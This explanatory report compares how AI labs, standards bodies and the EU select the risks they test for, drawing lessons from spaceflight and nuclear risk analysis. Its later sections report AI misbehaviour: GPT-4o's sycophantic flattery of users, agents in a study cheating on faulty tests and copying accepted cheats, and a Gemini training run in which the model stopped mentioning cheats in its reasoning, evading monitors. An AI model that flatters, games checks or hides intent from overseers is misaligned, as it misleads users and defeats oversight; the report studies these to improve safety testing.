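| Criterion | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe a causal path from the capability to severe harm | Dangers whose mechanism nobody has worked out |
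| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm | Dangers that nobody can test for, or that only governments can |
| Severe | The path could lead to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths | An accident that could kill 500 people at most |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with so little skill, using the tools of 2021 | Harms that people could already cause just as easily |
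| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it | Slow harms that society could still correct |

A risk has to meet all five criteria, so a serious risk can be excluded for reasons that have little to do with its severity. OpenAI tracked nuclear threats in 2023 but made them a research category in 2025. It gave two main reasons. Building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment that are very hard to get, and much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. The first reason suggests that the risk is small, but the second would keep nuclear weapons off the list even if the risk were large, because it makes the risk hard for OpenAI to measure.

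OpenAI explained the removal of persuasion less clearly. It wrote that many of the problems need society-level solutions and that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria, but it didn't say which criterion persuasion fails. It seems to have meant severity, because the same sentence refers to its definition of severe harm. But propaganda has helped bring about massacres far above OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The "net new" criterion might have been a better argument, since people organised those massacres without AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticises both OpenAI and Meta for publishing criteria without showing how the excluded categories fail them.

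The criteria also leave a lot to judgement. Almost any crime counts as "net new" if AI makes it easy enough. OpenAI divided its old category of model autonomy into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. It tracked only self-improvement because its threat models for the other two weren't mature enough.

OpenAI doesn't claim that its list is complete, although it writes that it believes "a limited number" of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. In the 2023 version, one of the framework's five main elements was a continual search for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version has no such element, and finding new categories is no longer a stated goal. OpenAI now promises a "holistic" risk assessment that draws on its own research and outside experts, and a review of the tracked categories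 from time to time or when it learns something significant. A new category could still emerge from this process.

The events of 2026 don't seem to have changed the list of tracked risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and in September it used the framework to give a model its first Critical rating (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). The revision OpenAI promised after the Hugging Face breach mainly concerns safeguards during training, such as monitoring and the isolation of research computers. Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for a written safety argument before each large training run continues. These changes are useful, but they concern how the company handles dangers it already knows about.

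### Expert judgement and threat modelling

Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely more on threat modelling. Their experts imagine who or what could cause a disaster with a model's help, trace the steps, and work out which capability the model would need. This resembles the backward reasoning of a fault tree, but the experts choose the disasters by judgement and usually publish only the results.

Google DeepMind calls the resulting thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company later widened biosecurity to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and replaced autonomy with an exploratory section on models that might deceive or evade their overseers. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation.

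OpenAI had removed persuasion only five months before Google DeepMind added a closely related risk, though both companies had much the same research to go on. They may have disagreed about the evidence, but they were also using different standards. OpenAI gives numbers for severe harm. Google DeepMind, as Stelling and colleagues point out, refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. A vague standard makes it easier for a company to add a risk, but harder for outsiders to argue that it has wrongly left one out.

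Anthropic has changed its list of risk dimensions several times. In 2025 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had formal thresholds for two areas, weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Cyber operations were on a separate list of capabilities that needed more investigation. The February 2026 version has headings for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, high-stakes sabotage by an AI system, and automated research in key fields. Sabotage is new as a separate heading, and nuclear and radiological weapons no longer have one.

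The 2025 policy came closer than most to setting a standard for its list of risks. For models that needed comprehensive testing, Anthropic promised to make "a compelling case" that it had mapped "the most likely and consequential threat models". This is a claim of sufficiency rather than completeness, similar to Kaplan's requirement that an analyst find at least all the important scenarios. The promise would have been more useful if Anthropic had specified how to show that an unmapped threat was less likely or less serious than the mapped ones.

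When Anthropic (2026) explained the February rewrite of its policy, it acknowledged that the first two years had shown shortcomings as well as benefits. For example, the company often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold because the science of evaluation wasn't good enough, even though its list of risks was short. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the new structure, in which the company makes recommendations for the whole industry, publishes a safety roadmap and issues Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review.

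A written report can discuss a danger that has no threshold, so this format could make omissions less harmful. But Anthropic still largely decides what to discuss. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, considers the roadmap and reports valuable for transparency but points out that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". An expert worried about something the company has overlooked would need a way to get it into the report.

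### Negotiated lists

Other lists come from groups whose members have different interests. MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, developed the AILuminate safety benchmark with companies, academics and civil society groups. Version 1.0, from December 2024, tests chatbots on 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, hate, defamation and breaches of privacy.

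Version 0.5, from April 2024, listed 13 categories but had tests for only seven. Its developers said they had left out several important hazards because including them wasn't yet feasible. Version 1.0 had 12 categories, all with tests, but no longer had one for elections.

AILuminate's format also limits its scope. Evaluators send a chatbot a single written message and judge the reply, which works well for testing whether a model will write hate speech or explain how to poison someone. They can't use this format to test whether an agent would copy itself to another computer, or whether a lonely user would become dependent on the chatbot over six months. Adding a category for either risk would be useless without a different kind of test.

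The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used a large public working group and a public consultation to write its generative AI profile, published in July 2024. The profile also has 12 risks, but they are more varied, including information about weapons of mass destruction, false statements that a model presents confidently, environmental impacts, intellectual property, and supply chain problems. Ziosi and colleagues note that the profile treats how people use and misuse AI as an important source of risk in its own right, which the companies' lists of capabilities tend to neglect.

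NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was already empirical evidence and deliberately excluded speculative risks from more advanced future systems, though it acknowledged that some risks were unknown. Requiring evidence keeps a consultation from producing a list of imagined risks, but it also excludes every danger that hasn't yet begun to appear. OpenAI's "net new" criterion does almost the opposite by excluding harms that people could already cause without AI, so a developer that used both rules would have very little left to test.

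Negotiation makes a list broad, because each participant can argue for including the harms it knows about. But it also means the list can change when different people take power. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the general risk management framework that the profile is based on. The recommendation didn't rely on new measurements of these risks. An evaluator who adopts a negotiated list should therefore find out why its entries changed.

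### Regulation

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, combines a fixed list with a search. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must always assess four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
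- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Companies must also look for other systemic risks. A company first lists the risks that could stem from its model under five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It must consider what it knows about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which risks are systemic. The sources include what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and what its tools and access allow.

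A systemic risk has to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The first condition excludes harms that much simpler models could cause just as easily. For example, if an old, simple chatbot gives the same bad medical advice as the newest model, the advice may be dangerous without being a systemic risk.

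The code therefore doesn't treat the four named risks as a complete list. The five broad types are probably complete, or nearly complete, because almost any large harm affects "society as a whole". But, like STPA's four types of unsafe command, they don't help a company identify specific risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the company's public summary under the code, gives some evidence of how the search works in practice. It describes a process that uses internal research, outside experts and legal guidance, then lists the systemic risks OpenAI currently addresses, which are exactly the four that the code names. A good search might find only those four, but the summary lists no rejected candidates, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI considered and rejected a fifth risk or never looked hard for one. OpenAI's fuller submission to the AI Office may contain other risks,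 and one company isn't enough to judge the code by.

A framework may also name risks that nobody can measure. OpenAI's governance framework includes nuclear and radiological weapons because the regulation does, but repeats the argument that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The top two risk tiers in the category that covers these weapons describe only biological and chemical threats. The tiers for loss of control are "exploratory", except those for self-improvement. The regulated list is therefore longer than the one OpenAI chose for itself, but the risks with settled tests are much the same on both.

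The first draft of the code, from November 2024, named six risks, including large-scale discrimination and the automated use of models for AI research. In the final version, AI research is part of loss of control, and discrimination is one of the examples that companies should consider in their own search for risks. This change matters because a company must assess a named risk but can decide that an example isn't systemic for its model.

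### Comparing the lists

No framework in this table comes with a claim that its list is complete.

| Framework | Method | Entries | Notable omission and reason | Change to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Five criteria | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Persuasion, which "does not fit" the criteria | Removed persuasion, split up autonomy |
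| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3, 2026) | Threat modelling | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Cyber had no formal threshold in 2025, pending investigation | Added sabotage |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | Threat modelling | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Little explanation of omissions | Added manipulation |
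| MLCommons, AILuminate 1.0 (December 2024) | Negotiation | 12 kinds of harmful reply | Several hazards were not feasible to include | Removed elections |
| NIST, generative AI profile (July 2024) | Public consultation | 12 varied risks | Speculative future risks, for lack of evidence | Reworded some headings after the draft |
| EU, Code of Practice (July 2025) | Regulation | Four named risks and a search | Discrimination, left to the search | Cut the named risks from six to four |

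Chemical and biological weapons are the only danger that all six frameworks cover under a specific heading. This agreement is some evidence that these weapons are the most important risk, since each organisation could have disagreed, but it is weaker evidence than six separate investigations would be, because the organisations read each other's work. OpenAI, for example, credits Meta's framework for its criteria and Anthropic's policy for some of its reporting.

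The lists also differ because they support different decisions. A company deciding whether to release a model that might help start a pandemic needs a different list from one choosing a chatbot for a school. Defamation is on MLCommons' list but not on OpenAI's, and both choices are reasonable. Problems start when someone uses a list for a decision its writers didn't have in mind, for example by treating a good AILuminate grade as evidence that an agent is safe to run unsupervised.

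### How well do companies identify risks?

Companies scored low in the most detailed comparison so far. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish them. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers scored different areas, and two more reviewed all the results.

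The median score for risk identification was 16%. OpenAI scored highest at 32%, followed by Anthropic at 26%, Meta at 23%, and Google DeepMind and xAI at 22% each. Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored lowest, at 7% each. Anthropic's score is for its 2025 policy, before the rewrite.

| Task | Best results | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the known risks | OpenAI 63%, Google DeepMind 43% | Most companies monitor two to four areas |
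| Explain why other risks are excluded | Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 score above 10% | Nine companies score 10% or less |
| Search for unknown risks | Nobody scores above 10% | Nearly all score 0% on finding new areas of risk |
| Model how risks lead to harm | Meta 41%, xAI 31% | Between 4% and 29% |

The third row matters most for completeness. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses) may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the 12 companies commits to a process for finding kinds of risk that aren't already on its list. On other criteria, a company could improve greatly by copying its competitors. A framework that combined the best score on every risk identification criterion would get 47%, about three times the median. Copying wouldn't help with unknown risks, because no company has a good process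 for finding them.

Meta's approach is the closest to that of safety engineers. It starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, then describes scenarios that could produce them and capabilities that would make those scenarios possible. xAI sets out five concrete steps in developing a biological or chemical weapon. The frameworks give some of the scenarios, but no company publishes scores for their probability or severity, the other two parts of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets.

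These scores are based on documents, and a company may do more than it writes down. Anthropic, for example, had described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper, but Stelling and colleagues counted only what was in the frameworks, because they couldn't tell whether the practice had continued. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how well the company carried it out. A careful company could therefore score lower than a careless one that wrote a longer document. Still, the assessors can reasonably reply that outsiders can hold a company only to what it has published.

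There are also reasons to be cautious about these scores. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The scores reward detail as well as breadth. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four areas the assessors suggested, but it scored 20 points below OpenAI on known risks, apparently because OpenAI divided autonomy into more parts. The assessors' four areas are also close to the four in the EU code, so if both lists omit the same risk, a company could omit it too without losing marks on this criterion.

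Ziosi and colleagues help to explain why the scores are so low. They reviewed each stage of risk management and classified the unsolved problems by cause. In risk identification they found five:

| Open problem | Cause |
|---|---|
| Accounting for a model's tools, settings and users as well as its capabilities | Companies don't apply what is already known |
| Finding risks that come from complex interactions, and unknown risks | Established methods don't fit |
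| Finding possible events that have never happened before | Established methods don't fit |
| Judging how well safeguards work when they have a short track record | Experts don't agree |
| Anticipating harms that appear only after other companies build products on the model | Established methods don't fit |

By this count, companies could solve only one of the five problems with methods already known to work. That problem still matters, because many frameworks have entries for what the model can do but none for what someone has connected it to. The other four need new research, so a low score isn't always a sign of laziness. Two of the people who scored the frameworks also worked on the Oxford review, so the two assessments are not entirely independent.

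Taxonomies and collections such as the MIT AI Risk Repository can reduce blind spots, but the review by Ziosi and colleagues cites an earlier warning by Koessler and Schuett that a taxonomy without empirical data may look more complete than it is. Readers could be less likely to question the completeness of a long, neat list than of a short one.

### The case for a short list

OpenAI has made the fullest case for keeping the list short. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which announced the 2025 version, it promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". In the framework, OpenAI explains that it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Every tracked category requires a threat model, capability thresholds, tests for each new model the framework covers, and safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Each extra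 category therefore adds recurring work, and OpenAI releases models more often than it used to.

Measurability matters because the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It would be hard to attach such a drastic response to a category that nobody can measure. If the threshold were vague, the company could always argue that the model hadn't crossed it, and the commitment would mean little.

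Longer lists of risk categories also produce more false alarms. Suppose the test for each category has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, and the errors are independent. With three categories, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With 30 categories, it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Staff who see false alarms on about four out of five safe releases will soon learn to ignore all alarms, including real ones.

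Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them immature, with few clear theories of how harm would occur. For manipulation, OpenAI argues that monitoring how people use a model after release is often better than testing it beforehand. This is plausible, because an influence operation depends on thousands of accounts and a real audience, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But with this approach, the company would detect the danger only after the model was in use.

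These are good reasons for spending most of the testing budget on a few categories, but they don't show that the other risks are small. The false alarm problem, for instance, comes from attaching a demanding response to every entry. OpenAI has shown that this isn't necessary by listing its research categories without thresholds that would stop a release. A developer could do the same for a much longer list, recording each risk it had considered, which criterion the risk failed, and what new evidence would change the decision.

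OpenAI's remaining defence is that the *Preparedness Framework* is only one part of its safety work. OpenAI handles persuasion through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Less than two weeks after dropping persuasion from the framework, it released a ChatGPT update that it had to withdraw for flattering users too much, so it matters in practice whether these other processes catch what the framework leaves out. If the defence is right, an outsider would need to check the combined coverage of all these processes. That would take a single document matching each risk to the process responsible for it, and OpenAI's two frameworks do this for only some of the risks.

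## What have earlier risk lists missed?

Engineers can check some old risk lists against what later went wrong, because the machines they covered ran for decades. On new and complicated machines, the dangers that analysts overlooked or underrated were often several times larger than the ones they had counted. AI systems are too new for statistics like these, but incidents and experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide an example of each kind of gap: a missing dimension, a dangerous combination, and a test that doesn't measure what it should.

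### The Space Shuttle

In 2011, Teri Hamlin and colleagues estimated how dangerous the Space Shuttle had really been at each launch. They used its last full risk model, which included the lessons of the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, and adjusted it to match the vehicle's design at the time of each flight. For the first flight, they got a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared the 2011 estimates with earlier predictions:

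| Analysis | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| Wiggins | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 |
| First limited-scope assessment | 1 in 131 |
| Limited-scope assessment of 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full-scope assessment | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 |
| Hamlin and colleagues, looking back at the first flight | 1 in 12 |

The Shuttle became safer over the years, so only the two early predictions, by Wiggins and Weatherwax, can fairly be compared with the retrospective figure for the first flight. Both were too optimistic. Weatherwax's risk estimate was about a third of that figure, and Wiggins' lowest was less than an eight-hundredth of it.

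Benjamin and colleagues then estimated how much of the risk a careful analyst could have predicted. They removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents from the retrospective model, by giving booster failures and debris strikes the low probabilities they had at the end of the programme. Just before the 25th flight, on which *Challenger*'s crew died, the actual risk was about 5 times what a detailed analysis would have predicted. Before the 87th flight, it was still about 3 times the predictable risk.

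The flight record can't confirm these factors by itself. If the chance of losing the crew was 1 in 12 on every flight, there was only a 12% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely, as they did. If the risk was a fifth of that, 1 in 60, the chance was 67%. But the lower risk also makes a loss on the 25th flight less likely, so the whole sequence of 24 safe flights and then a loss has a probability of about 1% either way. The factor of 5 therefore depends on what investigators learned about the causes of the accidents, and on whether the final model was right.

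The factor could also be too low, because it includes only the dangers that the two accidents revealed. Any other fault that could have destroyed a Shuttle, but never did and was never noticed, is missing from both sides of the comparison.

Both accidents happened because one part damaged another in a way that had little to do with their normal functions. On *Challenger*, hot gas leaked past a seal in a booster and reached the external fuel tank, which ruptured. On *Columbia*, foam from the tank punctured the wing during launch, and hot plasma entered through the hole when the Shuttle returned. Benjamin and colleagues point out that testing subsystems separately tends not to reveal interactions like these. Tests of the whole vehicle in flight conditions could reveal them, but they cost too much to run enough of them to show that an accident is unlikely.

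The risk also changed when NASA changed the vehicle. Redesign after *Challenger* cut the total risk by about 40%. To comply with a federal workplace safety directive, NASA later stopped using Freon when it applied the foam. More debris then hit the Shuttle during launch, and the total risk rose by about 80%. Even a perfect risk assessment completed before that change would have been badly out of date.

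### How quickly do engineers find what they missed?

Other rockets provide larger samples. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of the world's 4,378 launch attempts failed. Benjamin and colleagues compared the early failure rates of three families of rocket with their later ones, and estimated how far the initial risk exceeded the part due to known causes:

| Rocket | Initial risk divided by known risk | Circumstances |
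|---|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz | About 10 | Soviet engineers developed them under extreme time pressure |
| Atlas | About 3 | American engineers developed it under moderately strong time pressure |
| Delta | About 1 | Engineers based it on an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the unreliable parts |

Delta did well partly because its engineers learned from Thor, which failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year. Dividing failures into known and unknown causes also takes some judgement, because counting failures gives only the total.

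Early commercial nuclear reactors had a similar record. Their cores melted at 4 to 10 times the rate that a pioneering 1975 study had predicted. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the overlooked and underrated risks of a new system can commonly be 4 or 5 times as large as the known ones, although they warn that most of their data come from spaceflight.

For all the launch vehicles they studied, total risk halved after about 40 flights. They think the rate was similar because engineers fixed the cause of each failure once it appeared. This is encouraging for anyone who can tolerate the failures, but it wouldn't be acceptable to learn about AI-assisted pandemics this way. AI developers also replace their systems much faster than rocket engineers do, and lessons from past failures are most useful when the next system is nearly the same as the last.

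### Do different analysts find the same hazards?

In the early Shuttle predictions, Wiggins and Weatherwax assessed the same vehicle, but their estimates differed by a factor of between about 30 and 300. This spread doesn't show how far their lists of hazards overlapped, because they may have considered similar accidents and disagreed only about the probabilities. But a manager who had commissioned only one of the analyses would not have known that the other could differ so much.

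Lists of hazards can also vary a lot in length, with a fourfold difference between language models in the test by Tetteh and colleagues. Lists of the same length can still differ in content, as the FMEA and STPA lists for the image generators' training data did.

Comparing the entries is therefore more useful than comparing the totals. Suppose two teams each find 20 real hazards in a chemical plant, and 12 of them are on both lists. Together the teams found 28 hazards, so each missed at least 8. There may also be hazards that neither team found, and the size of the overlap gives some indication of how many.

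### A missing dimension: the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

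The company had tested the update in several ways, which it described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

| Check | What it covered | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | They weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful | Some testers thought it felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style |
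| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | A sycophantic model can harm a user who has no bad intentions |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | The users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI's tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons could not have revealed the problem either. The company acknowledged that its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. It had research projects on related matters, such as emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't yet added them to that process.

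The user trial was also a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of rating used to train the model. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks made it more agreeable. If people tend to reward flattery, their ratings skew both the training and the check, much as an incomplete patient record undermines both the clinic's agent and its drug-interaction checker.

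The case also involved an interaction. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new ratings and better use of memory and recent data, may have caused the sycophancy together, though each had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company thinks they weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A good test for sycophancy could have caught the result even if nobody understood the interaction, so the missing dimension was the more important gap.

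OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its release tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when it could measure them only imperfectly. By August, it was also training models to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones.

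These are large improvements, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained this way may learn to give answers that the grader wrongly scores well. The trials with real users are better evidence than the fixed test, but if OpenAI graded both with the same method, any sycophancy that method misses would be missing from both results.

Adding sycophancy to the list did not cover related risks. In August, OpenAI was still researching emotional dependency and mental distress, which it found hard to measure partly because they seemed rare. In October, it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 750,000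 people based on April's figure of 500 million users.

The new tests also showed how the August version of GPT-5 had been doing on these dimensions:

| Test of difficult conversations | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50% of replies acceptable | 97% |
| Mental health, such as signs of psychosis or mania | 27% | 92% |

OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the August model failed less often in ordinary use than in these conversations. But it still had a serious weakness that its release tests hadn't measured. Less than four months earlier, the company had withdrawn an update for almost the same reason.

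### An interaction: cheating in teams of agents

AI agents that rarely cheat when they work alone may cheat nearly every time after one of them gets away with it. Vaid (2026) found this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

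Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written to get round the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. A dishonest one could, for example, write code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

In some experiments, agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could read a record of their teammates' previous submissions. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The main results were:

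| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence explaining how the check accepted work | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |

A rough calculation shows why the 7% is misleading. Suppose 16 agents each independently have a 7% chance of cheating in the first round. There is a 69% chance that at least one cheats. If the check accepts that work, every agent reads the record, and the last two rates in the table apply, on average about 66% of agents will cheat in the next round. An evaluator who multiplied the individual rate by the number of agents would expect about one cheat per team.

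Testing each agent in isolation can rank models' safety incorrectly. With no accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and gpt-5.6-terra 17%, so gpt-4.1 looked safer. With one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time and gpt-5.6-terra 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may also depend on the setting.

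Catching the cheats helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. The record contained the cheat's working code as well as the verdict on it. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the check accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for one marked as accepted.

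The behaviour also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Agents could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

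However, all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule on a second problem, so cheating doesn't always spread. Every task in the study was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The study therefore shows that the interaction can be very strong, but it provides little evidence of how often it occurs in companies that use teams of agents.

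Part of the gap also came simply from the agents' instructions. When agents worked alone but their instructions included the sentence about how the check accepted work, 30 out of 68 cheated. An evaluator could have found much of the problem without a team by giving a single agent the instructions it would get in real use. The 94% was much harder to predict from any test on one agent.

### A measure that failed: Gemini's written reasoning

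Developers read a model's written reasoning to look for signs of cheating. Google found that these signs can become less frequent while the model's behaviour gets worse. In October 2026, alongside *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the company described a small training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for cheating to the model's written reasoning. Google didn't use the run in any model it released.

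Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training:

- words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning
- features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in its solutions
- the share of cheats that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

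Suppose the model cheated 100 times in a given number of tasks at the start of training. It would have mentioned about 89 of these cheats and left about 11 unmentioned. If the features in its solutions are a good guide to actual cheating, there would be 126 cheats in the same number of tasks by the end, about 80 of them mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Someone who counted only the mentioned cheats would see a 10% fall, and someone who searched for suspicious words would see a 61% fall. Both would conclude that training was going well, even though unmentioned cheats had roughly quadrupled.

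In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, Google found that the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a bigger model.

Google's list already covered cheating, in the safety report's section on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach", so adding another heading would not have helped. A second measure exposed the problem, namely the solutions themselves, which the penalty on the reasoning affected less directly. If Google had read only the reasoning, nothing would have prompted it to look further.

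The same accident has happened elsewhere. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought, the model's written reasoning) warns that such errors give developers a misleading picture of their models, and that later models trained on the same reasoning could partly inherit the problem. Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading the CoT, as the paper also notes, so an unreliable CoT would do much less damage there.

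A measure can also be missing when a model is released. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. A model with this ability could more easily hide its intentions from anyone reading its reasoning, so the result affects how far people should have trusted a whole class of earlier tests.

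### Could anyone have foreseen these gaps?

Accidents can look foreseeable in hindsight, so the best evidence that someone should have seen one coming is what people wrote or did beforehand. That evidence differs across the AI cases.

OpenAI knew about sycophancy before the April 2025 update. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. Researchers outside the release team had also studied it. Vaid cites a 2023 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues on models' tendency to agree with their users. The company could have written a test before the update without any new discovery, but nobody had shown that this update would be so much worse than earlier ones.

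Google's result was also broadly predictable. In 2025, Baker and colleagues had used a monitor's reading of a model's reasoning as part of the model's training reward. Under strong pressure, the model continued to cheat and wrote reasoning that hid its intent. Developers therefore knew why they shouldn't penalize a model's reasoning during training. The remaining mistake was in carrying this out, which a list of risk dimensions can't prevent.

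The swarm study falls in between. Researchers had already written about collusion and conformity among AI agents, and Vaid expected an accepted cheat to spread because people also tend to follow what their group approves. A risk list could reasonably have included "bad behaviour spreading between agents" before the experiments. The jump from 4% to 94% would have been much harder to predict, and the size of the effect determines whether the risk should change a decision.

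A warning that proved right doesn't by itself show that people should have acted on it, because many similar warnings may have proved wrong. Suppose 5 in every 100 updates have a serious problem, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. They would raise doubts about 4 bad updates and 19 good ones, so only 17% of their doubts would be justified. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. A 17% chance of a serious problem wouldn't justify cancelling every update that made a tester uneasy, but it would easily justify a few more days of testing, and OpenAI now accepts that it should have paid closer attention.

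It is sometimes unclear whether earlier lists missed anything. Benjamin and colleagues class the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as a known risk. They acknowledge that some people would call it an underrated one, but argue that one such accident can't rule out that the estimates were right and an extremely rare event happened. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) attributes the loss of cooling in one of the reactors to a failure to understand how its valves would work under degraded conditions, which engineers could have analysed beforehand.

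These views are compatible, since a known type of accident can include a detail that nobody had studied. But they lead to different conclusions about the risk analysis, and we can't tell from the accident alone which is more important. Garrick, who helped write the 1981 definition of risk, thinks that incompleteness is the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis and that most incompleteness is avoidable. He argues that analysts know how to do more complete assessments, but "we just choose not to do them", often because regulations don't require them.

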